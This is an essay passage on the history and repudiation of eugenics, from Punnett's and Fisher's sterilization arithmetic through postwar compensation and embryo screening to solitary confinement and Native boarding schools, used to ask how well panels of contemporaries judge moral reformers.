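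Now suppose nobody with the trait has children. The remaining parents make up 1 − *q*² of the population, and the carriers among them pass on the variant half the time. In the next generation its frequency is

*q*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*²) = *q* / (1 + *q*)

Repeating this step, and writing *q*₀ for the starting frequency, gives the frequency after *n* generations:

*q*ₙ = *q*₀ / (1 + *n* *q*₀)

To cut the trait from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, *q* has to fall from 0.1 to about 0.0316, which takes about 22 generations. Going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 takes 90.

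| Generations without children among people with the trait | Frequency of the gene | People with the trait per 10,000 | Carriers per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 100 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 83 | 1,653 |
| 3 | 0.077 | 59 | 1,420 |
| 22 | 0.031 | 10 | 605 |
| 90 | 0.010 | 1 | 198 |

Progress slows because carriers hold a larger share of the remaining copies of the gene as the trait becomes rarer. Punnett estimated that reducing feeble-mindedness in the United States from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would take over 250 generations, or about 8,000 years. The formula gives 298 generations.

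Opponents of sterilization used these figures, but Punnett was a committed eugenicist. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) notes that he wanted a faster method and suggested identifying carriers and restricting their reproduction too. In the example above, this would have meant restricting 18% of the population. The geneticist Lionel Penrose (1946) later estimated that about two people in three carry at least one serious recessive defect. A government that consistently restricted carriers would therefore have to restrict most of its citizens.

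In 1924, R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, replied to Punnett by showing that the same assumptions looked much more encouraging if one counted the reduction in each generation. The trait would fall by 17.4% in one generation and by over 40% in three, as the table also shows. Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues (2021) report in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* that he gave a reduction of "over 11%" for a trait that began at 3 in 1,000, though the formula gives about 10%.

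Fisher also rejected two of Punnett's assumptions. He thought that several genes were probably involved and that feeble-minded people tended to marry each other. If two people with a recessive trait have children, all the children have it, so such marriages would concentrate the gene in the people who would be sterilized. His reasoning was sound, but part of his evidence came from Goddard.

Britain's Eugenics Society handed out thousands of copies of Fisher's article. The society's president, Bernard Mallet, asked Fisher for another pamphlet, "something technical and rather difficult to understand", to impress doctors (Aylward and McGuire, 2025, *Defective data*). Mallet wanted readers to defer to a formula they could not follow, the kind of misplaced trust Buchanan describes.

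Doctors were not convinced by Fisher's figure. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold had found that only about 5% of people certified as mentally deficient had a parent who was also certified, so sterilizing certified people could reduce the number by 5% at most. On Punnett's assumptions, about 19% should have had at least one affected parent. Some parents had surely escaped certification, but the gap was large enough to cast doubt on the model. By the end of 1930 the Society had dropped Fisher's figure from its pamphlets, and the following year Parliament defeated the Society's bill for voluntary sterilization by 167 votes to 89.

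On Punnett's assumptions, sterilizing 100 people in every 10,000 would mean 17 fewer cases in the next generation. Punnett and Fisher disagreed about some facts, but whether the state may sterilize 100 people for that benefit is a moral question that no calculation can settle.

### What the scientific critics wanted

Bad science alone does not explain eugenics, because although some scientists who recognized the flaws in the science gave up eugenics, many only wanted to improve how it was done.

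Herbert Jennings, a zoologist at Johns Hopkins, published one of the broadest attacks in 1924, partly based on testimony he had prepared for Congress against Laughlin's claims about immigrants. He argued that the same genes can produce very different people in different conditions, and that the idea of one gene for each characteristic could no longer be defended. His colleague Raymond Pearl, the former eugenicist, published his own attack in 1927.

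In the same year as Jennings, the black psychologist Horace Mann Bond challenged the racial conclusions that eugenicists drew from the army intelligence tests by showing how unequal the schools for black and white children were. Lockhart and Satya-Murti find in *Promoting early 20th century American eugenics under the guise of science* that the *Journal of Heredity* made little attempt to moderate its most extreme claims afterwards. In 1935 it published a favourable review of the first year of German sterilization.

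Heron and Pearson, by contrast, criticized Davenport and Goddard because they feared that careless work would "cripple the progress of eugenics". The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane thought much American eugenics had about as much support in science as the Inquisition had in the gospels. Yet he remained open all his life to using science to guide human evolution.

The clearest example is the Geneticists' Manifesto of 1939. Its 23 signatories included Haldane and two other left-wing scientists, Hermann Muller and Lancelot Hogben. They argued that genetic comparisons between classes would mean little without a more equal economy. But they were still asking how to improve the world's population genetically, and they thought the average person could come close to the level of the most gifted within a fairly small number of generations. They corrected many of the older eugenicists' factual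 errors and rejected their class prejudice, but kept a version of their goal.

Penrose went further and rejected the goal of eugenics. His survey of patients at an institution in Colchester, published in 1938, traced mental deficiency to a complicated mixture of genetic and environmental causes. Using statistical methods that Fisher had invented, he later argued that a slightly better environment could easily outweigh any effect of differences in birth rates. Aylward and colleagues conclude from such cases that better genetic science helped both supporters and opponents of eugenics, and did not by itself end it.

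Scientists who knew better also sometimes kept quiet. In 1934, after a Nazi official had defined Jews by their percentage of "Jewish blood", a member of Britain's Genetical Society proposed letting its committee speak publicly on scientific questions about heredity. Haldane, then president, privately opposed the Nazis but feared splitting the society, and members rejected the proposal by ten votes to five. This supports Buchanan's view that institutions matter, since most of the public could learn what geneticists knew only if geneticists told them.

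Davenport's case points the other way. In *Simple Liars, Damned Liars, Davenport the Expert, and Scientific Critics of Eugenics* (2024), the physician Thomas Matthew Morgan concluded that Davenport and his friend and critic, the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, understood the science in much the same way, and that Davenport was careful or reckless depending on what served his interests. Allen describes a 1928 article in which Davenport accepted that environment plays a part in crime, but then discussed heredity almost exclusively.

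If Davenport already knew the limits of his evidence, ignorance cannot explain his politics. But he was a leader of the movement and unusually well informed. Most Americans who approved of sterilization had never read a paper on genetics, and false beliefs probably mattered much more for them.

### Whether the right facts would have made it acceptable

One speaker in Astral Codex Ten's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, an imagined conversation about eugenics, insists that sterilizing people like Carrie Buck would have been no better if they really had been severely disabled and their children would probably have been too. A correct diagnosis would not have lessened the loss to Buck, who said in a 1980 radio interview quoted by WFAE that the operation had made her sad because "I wanted to have children."

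Huntington's disease is a clearer test because the eugenicists' picture of heredity is roughly true of it. One copy of a dominant gene is enough to cause this fatal brain disease, and each child of a person with the gene has an even chance of inheriting it. If nobody with the gene had children, the disease would almost disappear in a generation, so Punnett's arithmetic is not an objection here. Yet most educated people today would be appalled by a law that sterilized people with the gene against their will. They generally accept genetic testing that prospective parents choose for themselves, which Bodmer and colleagues contrast with measures meant to benefit society as a whole.

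This test relies on present opinion, but it does show that people who reject compulsory sterilization now are not just rejecting bad genetics.

The British committee of 1934, on which Fisher sat, agreed with American legislators that heredity was important enough to justify a new law, but it recommended only voluntary sterilization and firmly rejected compulsion. The distinction between the two was not perfectly clear, because a parent or guardian could consent for a patient who was unable to. Four years earlier, Pope Pius XI had argued against compulsion without relying on genetics at all.

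So people could reach the right verdict on compulsion without correct genetics, and correct genetics does not guarantee agreement. Kershnar and another philosopher in the Buffalo discussion disagreed about sterilizing people with severe cognitive disabilities, though neither relied on Goddard's theory. Kershnar thinks the old programmes were wrong because they were coercive, but he defends sterilization in these cases, partly on the grounds that such people cannot consent to pregnancy or look after a child. The other philosopher preferred supervision and contraception, and pointed out that relatives could help to raise the child.

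Unlike the moral account, the factual account explains how many people could have supported eugenics even if their principles were not very different from those of people today. Someone today who accepts quarantine for a dangerous disease might also have accepted compulsory sterilization if he had believed that hereditary defects were about to ruin his civilization.

But the false beliefs came partly from bad values. "Feeble-minded" was partly a moral judgment presented as a medical one, as when officials counted an unmarried woman's pregnancy as a symptom. A court probably would not have accepted a baby's reaction to a coin as evidence against a senator's daughter. Officials accepted such weak evidence for an irreversible operation because they cared too little about the people it would harm. False beliefs probably account for much of the public's support, but compulsory sterilization would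 have been wrong even without them. Better values would also have led more people to check the facts.

### What a test of verdicts would miss

Suppose a doctor in 1912 passes the agreement test by giving the same answers as a panel of people today on all twenty settled cases. He thinks it is wrong to burn cats, to steal or to torture, and wrong to injure an innocent person unless there is a grave danger to others. He still recommends sterilizing a young woman in an institution because he believes her children would be a grave danger.

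The test missed this because its questions supplied the facts. When a question describes a man who sets fire to a cat for fun, the judge does not have to find out whether he did it. Real advice usually depends on beliefs that the question does not state. So if eugenics failed on its facts, a panel with perfect values could still certify a eugenicist.

If the fault lay in values, an agreement test could in principle detect it. Testers could ask the judge whether the state should be allowed to forcibly sterilize a woman whose children really would each have a 50% chance of inheriting a terrible disease. A judge who had rejected sterilization only because of doubts about the genetics would now accept it. But the test works only if the panel has the right answer, and eight of the nine justices who decided Carrie Buck's case would probably have given the wrong one.

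Testers could combine the two approaches by changing the facts in a case one at a time. For example, they could vary whether the condition is hereditary, or make the diagnosis doubtful, and see when the judge's verdict changes. They could also give the judge a real file, such as the evidence against Carrie Buck, and ask how much of it to believe. This would test whether the judge demands better evidence before recommending something irreversible.

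Grading the factual answers by whether they agree with experts would bring back the old problem, since most geneticists in 1912 would have sided with Goddard. But factual beliefs, unlike moral verdicts, often lead to checkable predictions. A judge who trusted Estabrook's test would have expected Vivian Buck to do badly at school. Her report card would have counted against that judge within a few years, even if people still disagreed about whether sterilization was wrong.

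## How eugenics was repudiated, and how final the verdict is

Vivian Buck earned good marks at school, but Virginia kept its sterilization law until 1974, more than forty years after her death. Other governments were about as slow. They gave up eugenics part by part and at different dates, and a few of its practices have survived or come back in another form.

### *Skinner v. Oklahoma* and the survival of *Buck v. Bell*

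Jack Skinner stole chickens in 1926 and committed armed robbery in 1929 and 1934. He was in prison in 1935 when Oklahoma passed its law on sterilizing people with three convictions. Skinner had a jury trial, but the jurors could consider only whether a vasectomy would damage his general health. Oklahoma's supreme court approved the operation by five votes to four.

In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the law touched "one of the basic civil rights of man", but he decided the case on the narrow point that Oklahoma had exempted embezzlers. A stranger who stole from a till three times could be sterilized, but a clerk who embezzled the same sums could not. Douglas declined to say whether criminal tendencies are hereditary or whether sterilization was a cruel punishment.

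Chief Justice Harlan Stone objected only that Skinner had had no chance to show that his tendencies were not hereditary. He cited *Buck v. Bell* with approval and thought a state could sterilize people after a proper inquiry. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that there were "limits to the extent to which a legislatively represented majority may conduct biological experiments" on a minority, but he put off deciding what those limits were.

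The Supreme Court has never overruled *Buck v. Bell*. *Buck v. Bell in the Aftermath of Dobbs v. Jackson* (Derrig, 2025) describes how a federal court in Virginia relied on the decision in 1981 to reject a constitutional claim on behalf of more than 5,000 people whom the state had sterilized. Doctors had told many of them they were having some other, necessary operation. Virginia settled the case in 1985.

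The precedent's survival is weaker evidence of approval than it seems, because the court can overrule a decision only when somebody brings a suitable case, and the states have repealed nearly all the laws that would give rise to one. But Derrig counts 31 states that still allowed some involuntary sterilization in 2022, usually at the request of a disabled person's parents or guardian. The usual justification now is that the person could not look after a child, and heredity is seldom given as a reason.

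### Germany after 1945

Between January 1940 and August 1941, a secret German programme, T-4, gassed more than 70,000 patients from hospitals and institutions. Public unrest helped persuade Hitler to stop the gassing, but staff went on killing patients by starvation and overdose. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Final Solutions* estimates that 250,000 people died in this way by 1945. The German parliamentary report *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Kultur und Medien* (Schieder, Widmann-Mauz and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of about 300,000, along with about 400,000 forced sterilizations.

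At the doctors' trial in Nuremberg in 1946 and 1947, American judges convicted 16 of the 23 defendants and sentenced seven to death, including Karl Brandt, who had helped direct the killing of patients. The prosecutors also charged doctors with sterilization experiments in concentration camps, but not with the hundreds of thousands of sterilizations that the hereditary health courts had ordered. Such charges would have been awkward for an American court. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)* reports that Nazi defendants at Nuremberg cited the ruling in their defence.

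Many of the people responsible went back to their careers. In 1961 a West German parliamentary committee asked experts whether the state should compensate people the Nazi regime had forcibly sterilized. The experts, who included Hans Nachtsheim, a geneticist who still defended the 1933 sterilization law, and Werner Villinger, a psychiatrist who had sat on the hereditary health courts, advised against it. West Germany made its first payments, of 5,000 marks each, in 1980.

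Public remembrance came later still. The Bundestag, the German parliament, holds a ceremony for the victims of Nazism every January and first centred it on murdered patients in 2017, Chase (2017) reported in *Germany remembers Nazi 'euthanasia' victims*. Six years later the head of a disability charity complained that they were still "second-class victims", according to DW's *Recognize the disabled as Nazi-era victims* (2023). At the end of January 2025, when very few of the sterilized were still alive, the Bundestag voted unanimously to recognize both the murdered and the sterilized as people persecuted by the Nazi regime, one of the motion's initiators wrote in Politik & Kultur's *Den Opfern ihre Geschichte zurückgeben*.

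### Sterilization in democracies after the war

Japan's parliament unanimously passed a eugenic sterilization law in 1948, the year the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Legislators were worried about overpopulation and illegal abortions, and they wrote into the law the aim of preventing the birth of "inferior" descendants, according to the health ministry's chronology, *旧優生保護法に係るこれまでの経緯*. The law's supporters included Shizue Katō, a socialist member of parliament and Japan's best-known campaigner for birth control.

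Japanese doctors performed about 25,000 sterilizations under this law by 1996. About 16,500 of them did not require the patient's consent, because a local board could authorize the operation on a doctor's application. Doctors also performed about 59,000 abortions on eugenic grounds. The government now acknowledges that staff quite often deceived patients or explained nothing.

Sweden's laws led to about 63,000 sterilizations between 1935 and 1975, most of them on women. Historians disagree about how many were forced. Some women asked for the operation, but others signed a form because officials had made sterilization a condition of leaving an institution or getting an abortion. North Carolina sterilized about 7,600 people between 1929 and 1974, most of them after 1945. Unlike most states, it let social workers propose sterilizing people who had never been in an institution. By the late 1960s,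 most of the people it sterilized were black women.

| Place | End of the programme | People sterilized | First compensation | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1945 | About 400,000 | 1980 (West Germany) | 35 |
| North Carolina | 1974 | About 7,600 | 2013 | 39 |
| Virginia | 1974 | More than 5,000 | 2015 | 41 |
| Sweden | 1975 | About 63,000, some voluntarily | 1999 | 24 |
| Japan | 1996 | About 25,000, about a third with consent | 2019 | 23 |

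Apologies sometimes came before money. The governors of Virginia and North Carolina apologized in 2002. North Carolina later became the first American state to vote for compensation, setting aside $10 million, and Virginia followed with $25,000 for each survivor. Sweden paid about 1,600 people 175,000 kronor each after newspaper articles in 1997 embarrassed the government.

In Japan the victims had to sue, and the first case began in January 2018. The following year parliament offered each survivor 3.2 million yen. On July 3, 2024, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the sterilization provisions had violated the constitution and rejected the state's defense that the claims were too old. In response, parliament apologized that October and passed a law that gives 15 million yen, a little under $100,000 at the time, to each person sterilized and 5 million to a spouse.

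Few victims of Japan's former Eugenic Protection Law have collected compensation. By the end of September 2026 the government had received 2,847 claims of all kinds and approved 2,061, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *旧優生保護法の補償審査、第20回部会で49件中23件を認定*. Only 933 of the approvals were for the main compensation to people who had themselves been sterilized. Many of the other people who were sterilized have died, and some may never have learned what the surgeons did to them. The deadline for claims is January 2030.

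Japan's parliament unanimously passed both the 1948 law that allowed compulsory sterilization and the 2024 law to compensate its victims. Testers using the parliament as their panel could have counted compulsory sterilization as a settled case in either year, with opposite answers. A unanimous vote can also mean that nobody was paying much attention, which may be truer of 1948 than of 2024.

### New names for old institutions

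Eugenics societies and journals mostly changed their names well after the war. In 1954 the *Annals of Eugenics* became the *Annals of Human Genetics*, as its editor, Lionel Penrose, wished. He had rejected the goal of eugenics as well as the word. In the late 1960s the *Journal of Biosocial Science* replaced Britain's *Eugenics Review*, and the American *Eugenics Quarterly* became *Social Biology*. The American Eugenics Society dropped "eugenics" from its name in the early 1970s. The British society became the Galton Institute in 1989 and the Adelphi Genetics Forum in 2021.

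Renaming eugenics did not always mean rejecting it. Frederick Osborn, who led the American Eugenics Society and helped run the Population Council, wrote in 1968 that eugenic goals would probably be easier to reach under another name. Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist, became the first head of UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural agency. He wrote in 1946 that a radical eugenic policy would be politically impossible for many years, but he wanted the agency to keep studying the subject so that the unthinkable might become thinkable. Penrose's new title, by contrast, described what his journal actually published.

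### What changed people's minds

The usual explanation for the rejection of eugenics is that the Nazis discredited it. The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly, in *Defending Eugenics* (2018), calls their programmes "probably the main reason" that most people no longer take worries about hereditary decline seriously. Wilson (2019), in *Eugenics Undefended*, replies that people inside and outside the eugenics movement were already disputing its claims about race, genes and intelligence before 1933.

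The dates also suggest that the usual explanation is incomplete. North Carolina did most of its sterilizing after the public had learned about the death camps, and Japan passed its law three years after the war ended. Legislators there evidently thought their policies had little to do with Hitler. Advances in genetics explain the timing no better, since scientists had published the main objections by the mid-1920s.

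The repeals of the 1970s fit better with the rights movements of those years. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Alabama sterilized two black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, who were 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had signed the consent form with an X. The family's lawsuit led to federal rules on consent. In Japan, the ministry's chronology links the 1996 reform to progress in disability rights, and former patients and their lawyers later won the court ruling. In Germany, survivors' associations campaigned for decades for recognition.

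These dates do not prove that the movements caused the change, and the explanations are compatible. The Nazi example probably did more to discredit the word "eugenics" than to end the practice, but it gave later campaigners a comparison that legislators wanted to avoid. Much of the pressure came from people whom no tester in 1930 would have put on a panel. Medical writers of that time had classified many of them as incapable of judging for themselves.

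### What people rejected

People who later rejected eugenics might have been rejecting its compulsion, its racism or its aim of improving the population's heredity. A person can reject one of these without rejecting the others, and the official documents do not all condemn the same thing.

The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives adults of every race the right to marry and found a family. Anomaly, in *Race, Eugenics, and the Holocaust*, reads this as implicitly rejecting forced sterilization as well as racial laws. In 1950 UNESCO published a statement that all ethnic groups have much the same range of mental capacities. Several biologists objected, including Huxley and R. A. Fisher. They accepted that people of all races should have equal rights but doubted that science had shown them to be equal in ability.

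Anomaly also argues that the Holocaust was not an extension of Nazi eugenics. The early German sterilization law targeted "defective" Germans and did not single out Jews, and he thinks the main link between the murder of patients and the murder of Jews was the method of killing. Even if he is right, this does little to defend the German programme, because the patients whom doctors gassed in 1940 belonged to much the same groups that eugenicists had wanted to prevent from having children.

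Racism cannot have been the only thing wrong with eugenics either. Japan and Sweden sterilized mainly members of their own ethnic majorities, so a programme without racial prejudice could still have done much of the same harm.

Japan's legislators went further than the United Nations. In the preamble to the 2024 law, reproduced in こども家庭庁's *「旧優生保護法に基づく優生手術等を受けた者等に対する補償金等の支給等に関する法律」等の施行について* (2025), they called the aim of preventing the birth of "inferior" descendants mistaken. The law also compensates people who had agreed to the operation. On this view, eugenics would have been wrong even if every patient had consented.

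Yet many societies accept practices with a similar effect. Denmark has offered screening for Down syndrome to all pregnant women since 2004, and more than 95% of those who receive a diagnosis choose abortion. Danish parents make that choice for their own reasons, not as part of a state plan to improve the population. Still, the example shows that people have not rejected every effort to influence which children are born.

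### The case for liberal eugenics

Defenders of liberal eugenics think the old movement's worst fault was compulsion. In *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argued that the old eugenicists imposed one idea of a good human being on everybody, whereas a liberal state would let parents follow their own. Parents are already allowed to try to make a child healthier or cleverer through diet and schooling. If a genetic method were as safe and had the same effect, Agar saw no reason to forbid it just because it worked through genes.

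In a 2019 article on gene editing, Agar defended keeping the word "eugenics" for some of these choices. He distinguished morally wrong practices, which people should condemn, from morally problematic ones, which call for solutions. He considered eugenic gene editing morally problematic.

In *Procreative Beneficence* (2001), Julian Savulescu made the stronger claim that couples have a moral reason to choose, of the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. In his view, a couple with two embryos should normally choose the one with the lower risk of asthma. He applied the same reasoning to traits that are not diseases, including intelligence. He did not want the state to force parents to make these choices.

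Anomaly's *Defending Eugenics* extends the argument to society as a whole. He defines eugenics broadly, as any attempt to use reproduction to produce people with traits that help them thrive, and says that defending it does not require defending state coercion. His proposals include free contraception, more genetic counselling and licences for parents. Licensing parents is hard to call liberal, since someone would have to refuse licences and enforce the refusals. Anomaly has since worked for a company that screens embryos, the *Guardian* reported in 2024.

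### The critics

Wilson has worked with survivors of Alberta's sterilization law, which the Canadian province kept until 1972. He thinks Anomaly's definition leaves out most of what eugenicists did. They sorted people by whether their traits were good or bad and tried to reduce the number of people with bad ones. Galton wrote in 1908 that the "first object is to check the birth-rate of the Unfit".

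Wilson also argues that preventing someone's existence does not improve that person's well-being. If a couple discards an embryo with a gene for deafness, a different child is born, and no deaf child gains hearing. Savulescu's principle does not depend on any child being better off, because it compares the lives of different possible children. But Wilson's point counts against defending selection as a benefit to the child, like a vaccine.

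Several of Wilson's other complaints are about accuracy. Anomaly describes a consensus in behavioural genetics that Wilson says does not exist. Anomaly also takes moral principles from Justice Holmes's opinion in *Buck v. Bell* without mentioning that Carrie Buck was probably not disabled. These faults weaken Anomaly's article but do not affect Agar's or Savulescu's arguments.

Disability-rights critics object to the aim of eugenics itself. Adrienne Asch, a bioethicist who was blind and supported the right to abortion, argued with Erik Parens in 1999 that selecting against a disability lets one trait stand for a whole person. Prospective parents often know little about life with the condition, and much of what they fear comes from discrimination that society could reduce. Some evidence suggests that outsiders misjudge such lives. In *The disability paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick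 Devlieger found that 54% of the people with serious disabilities they interviewed called their quality of life good or excellent.

Defenders answer that people can want to prevent a condition without looking down on those who have it. Doctors recommend folic acid in pregnancy to prevent spina bifida, and hardly anyone takes this as an insult to people with spina bifida. The answer seems right about motives, but it applies less well to selection, in which parents reject a particular embryo because of what it would become. It also does little to address the pressure on parents to screen. If nearly everyone screens, parents who decline may find their neighbours or insurers less willing to help with the costs.

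### Embryo screening

Doctors have tested embryos for single-gene diseases since about 1990. During fertility treatment, they remove a few cells from each embryo, look for the variant that causes the disease, and transfer an embryo without it. This works well for Huntington's disease. Since about 2019, companies have also sold polygenic screening, which estimates the risk of common diseases by adding up the small effects of thousands of variants. Some also estimate height or intelligence.

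The likely gain is modest, for reasons that a short calculation makes clear. Suppose a score explains 5% of the variation in IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points. About half of the variation in such scores occurs between siblings, so the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of

15 × √(0.05 / 2) ≈ 2.4 points

The highest of five random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the top embryo of five would therefore gain about 2.8 points over choosing at random. Choosing from ten would raise the gain only to about 3.7 points. A score that explained 20% of the variation would double the gain.

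*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimated a similar gain of about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height. The IQ figure may still be too high, because scores for traits like intelligence partly reflect the homes people grew up in, and so predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. Thomas Hunt Morgan made much the same criticism of eugenicists' family trees in 1925.

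Screening can have a larger effect on the risk of some diseases, at least in relative terms. Lencz and colleagues (2021) calculated that choosing the lowest-risk embryo of five might cut the risk of schizophrenia by nearly half. But the usual risk is about 1%, so roughly 200 couples would have to choose this way to prevent one case. Turley and colleagues (2021) warned that the scores are less accurate for people without European ancestry, and that selecting for one trait can raise the risk of an unwanted one.

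The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics concluded in 2024 that polygenic embryo screening had unproven benefits and was not yet appropriate for clinical use. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine took a similar position late in 2025. Companies can nevertheless sell it legally in the United States. British clinics may test embryos only for conditions that the regulator has approved, but the *Guardian* reported in December 2025 that some patients in Britain had obtained their embryos' genetic data and sent it to an American company to have the embryos ranked.

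Most of these objections concern whether the method works, and better data could answer some of them. The public seems to care more about what the method is used for. In a survey of about 1,400 American adults that Furrer and colleagues published in 2024, 77% approved of screening embryos for physical diseases and 72% for psychiatric ones, but only 36% approved for behavioural traits and 30% for physical traits such as height. More than half were very concerned that screening might promote eugenics, so many of them must also have approved of screening for disease.

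### Scoring a verdict that has split

An agreement test might cover forced sterilization by the state, parents choosing embryos to avoid disease, and parents choosing embryos for height. Judging by the survey and by the laws that legislatures have repealed, a panel of American adults today would say that only choosing embryos to avoid disease should be allowed.

An enthusiastic eugenicist of 1912 might well have said yes to all three and would score one. A Catholic bishop of 1930, who opposed any interference with procreation, would presumably have said no to all three and would score two. If most people come to accept choosing embryos for height, as they came to accept in vitro fertilization, their scores will swap. These answers are guesses, since neither man was asked about embryos, but they show how much the result depends on which part of eugenics the testers ask about.

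Savulescu would say that the eugenicists pursued a good aim by terrible means, while Asch would say that the aim helped make those means seem acceptable. Anyone tallying which past moral vanguards were right or wrong therefore takes Asch's side by counting eugenics as a single error. It is safer to count compulsory sterilization as the error, because both reject it.

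## Other reformers' causes that were later rejected

Critics of agreement tests can admit that educated reformers were badly wrong about compulsory sterilization and still believe that such mistakes are rare. One way to check is to look for other causes with a similar history.

### Which causes count

A cause counts as similar to eugenics if educated reformers presented it as a moral advance, it went beyond what most people then believed or practised, and educated opinion later rejected it. Causes that educated people still argue about don't count. From the 1950s onwards, for example, reformers closed large mental hospitals in the name of freedom. Critics blame the reformers for leaving many sick people homeless, but opinion remains divided.

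The third condition limits the list to causes that failed, so the list can't show how often reformers' causes fail. But it can show whether eugenics is the only one, and how a panel from their own time would have judged the advocates of each cause.

Lobotomy is a weak example of an avant-garde moral position later rejected, though it often appears beside eugenics in lists of moral fads. Doctors cut nerve fibres in the frontal lobes of about 50,000 Americans in the 1940s and early 1950s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2026), an anonymous reader's account of a history by the neuroscientist Elliot Valenstein. They offered the operation as a treatment for schizophrenia, depression and anxiety, not as a moral reform. They were also not far ahead of their profession, which was already putting patients into comas with insulin. Mental hospitals were so overcrowded that almost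 any cheap treatment seemed worth trying.

Lobotomy also ended without much moral reckoning. In 1954 American doctors began prescribing chlorpromazine, which was cheaper, simpler and less permanent, and most of them stopped performing lobotomies. The episode is better evidence against trusting a profession's consensus than against trusting moral reformers.

### Solitary confinement

In 1787 a group of prominent Philadelphians met at Benjamin Franklin's house to discuss prisons. Most prisons were then large holding pens, where adults and children accused of anything from petty theft to murder lived together. The physician Benjamin Rush and others in the group wanted to replace these pens and public floggings with solitary confinement. According to the museum at Eastern State Penitentiary, the prison that resulted, they spent more than 30 years persuading the state to build it.

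The reformers had practical reasons as well as religious ones. Prisoners who never met could not plan escapes or teach each other crime, and silence would give them time to examine their consciences. *The Emergence, Reception, and Decline of the Pennsylvania System* (Rubin, 2026) describes how New York had already tried total isolation at Auburn prison in 1821 and gave it up in 1823, after prisoners went mad, injured themselves and in some cases killed themselves. The Philadelphians thought they could avoid these harms with bigger, better-ventilated cells, work, some education, and visits from approved outsiders.

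Eastern State opened in 1829. Each cell had central heating, a flush toilet and its own walled exercise yard, before the White House had running water. Prisoners wore hoods whenever they left their cells, to keep them from seeing the building or each other. The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who visited in 1831, thought solitude would lead prisoners to reflect and then to feel remorse.

Eastern State's main rival was Auburn's new system, in which prisoners slept alone but worked together by day, in silence and under threat of the whip. It was cheaper to build and its workshops earned more. For a few years even Auburn's supporters spoke well of Eastern State, because the disaster they had predicted did not happen. In 1834 and 1835, Pennsylvania's legislature investigated claims that brutal punishments at Eastern State had led to one prisoner's death and another's insanity. It largely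 cleared the administrators, but critics used the testimony as evidence for decades.

Charles Dickens became the best-known of these critics after a visit in 1842. He was sure that the system's designers meant well, but he considered their "slow and daily tampering with the mysteries of the brain" worse than any torture of the body. Yet he praised Auburn, where prisoners also fell ill, went mad and died. Rubin points out that the use of the whip there did not seem to trouble him.

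According to Adler's *The 'Dead Branch' in the History of the American Prison*, only two other American states, Rhode Island and New Jersey, adopted the Pennsylvania system, and Rhode Island dropped it within six years. The system was more popular in Europe. London's Pentonville prison opened in 1842 with 500 convicts in separate cells, according to *Making of the Modern Prison System*. In 1846 the first international prison congress endorsed the system. Its delegates came from the United States and 12 European countries, according to Rostad's *History of International Collaboration in Corrections* (1987). Belgium made solitary confinement state policy in the 1850s, The Low Countries reports. The museum counts more than 300 prisons worldwide that followed Eastern State's plan, but some may have copied the building without the isolation.

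The museum also says that the critics eventually prevailed, which Rubin disputes. Staff had broken the rules from the start by taking prisoners out to work in the kitchen and laundry, and sometimes by giving a prisoner who was losing his mind a sane cellmate. From 1866, overcrowding forced many more prisoners to share cells. The administrators had defended the system largely because it let them present themselves as humane and progressive, but by the 1870s they no longer cared much about it and had moved on to newer ideas, including inherited criminality. The state dropped the legal requirement to keep prisoners separate in 1913.

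Both accounts can be partly right, since critics had persuaded most American states long before Eastern State abandoned isolation. The idea that long isolation is kind and reforms people was later rejected, but prisons never stopped isolating prisoners. Eastern State later built windowless underground cells for punishment. Since 2015, United Nations standards have opposed keeping anyone in solitary confinement for more than 15 consecutive days.

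On an agreement test, the Pennsylvania reformers would probably have scored low with a panel of American state legislators in 1845, and they would have scored high with a panel of the 1846 delegates. A judge who objected to both the isolation and the whipping would not have scored well with either panel.

### Boarding schools for Native American children

Fifty years after Eastern State opened, the army officer Richard Henry Pratt founded the Carlisle Indian Industrial School, also in Pennsylvania. He wanted to take Native American children away from their tribes and turn them into English-speaking citizens. Many of his allies were Quakers and missionaries who, according to *History of the Carlisle Indian School*, were uncomfortable with policies of extermination and saw assimilation as the humane alternative.

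In *The Advantages of Mingling Indians with Whites*, an 1892 speech, Pratt took up a general's remark that the only good Indian was a dead one. He agreed only in the sense that "all the Indian there is in the race should be dead", so that the man could be saved. He argued from human equality. An Indian child, he said, "is born blank, like all the rest of us", and a white infant who grew up in a tribe would acquire its language and habits. He quoted the Declaration of Independence, and attacked reservations and separate tribal schools because they taught Indians that white people thought them incompetent. He argued that a country that took in more than 500,000 immigrants a year could surely absorb 250,000 Indians.

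Pratt's view of heredity was thus nearly the opposite of the eugenicists'. He believed that Native children were born with the same abilities as white children, which many of his educated contemporaries denied and most educated people today would accept. But he drew a terrible policy from this belief, and he saw nothing worth keeping in the children's own languages, families and religions. He even called slavery a blessing to black Americans, because it had forced them to live among English-speaking people.

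Native parents and children often resisted, but *The Red Man*, Carlisle's own newspaper, blamed other people. It complained of a Catholic priest who had begged members of a tribal council not to send their children away, and of an Arizona congressman who had insulted both the Apaches and the school in the House of Representatives. Neither man was an obvious champion of Native families, since the priest's church had its own schools to protect and the congressman evidently despised the people he represented.

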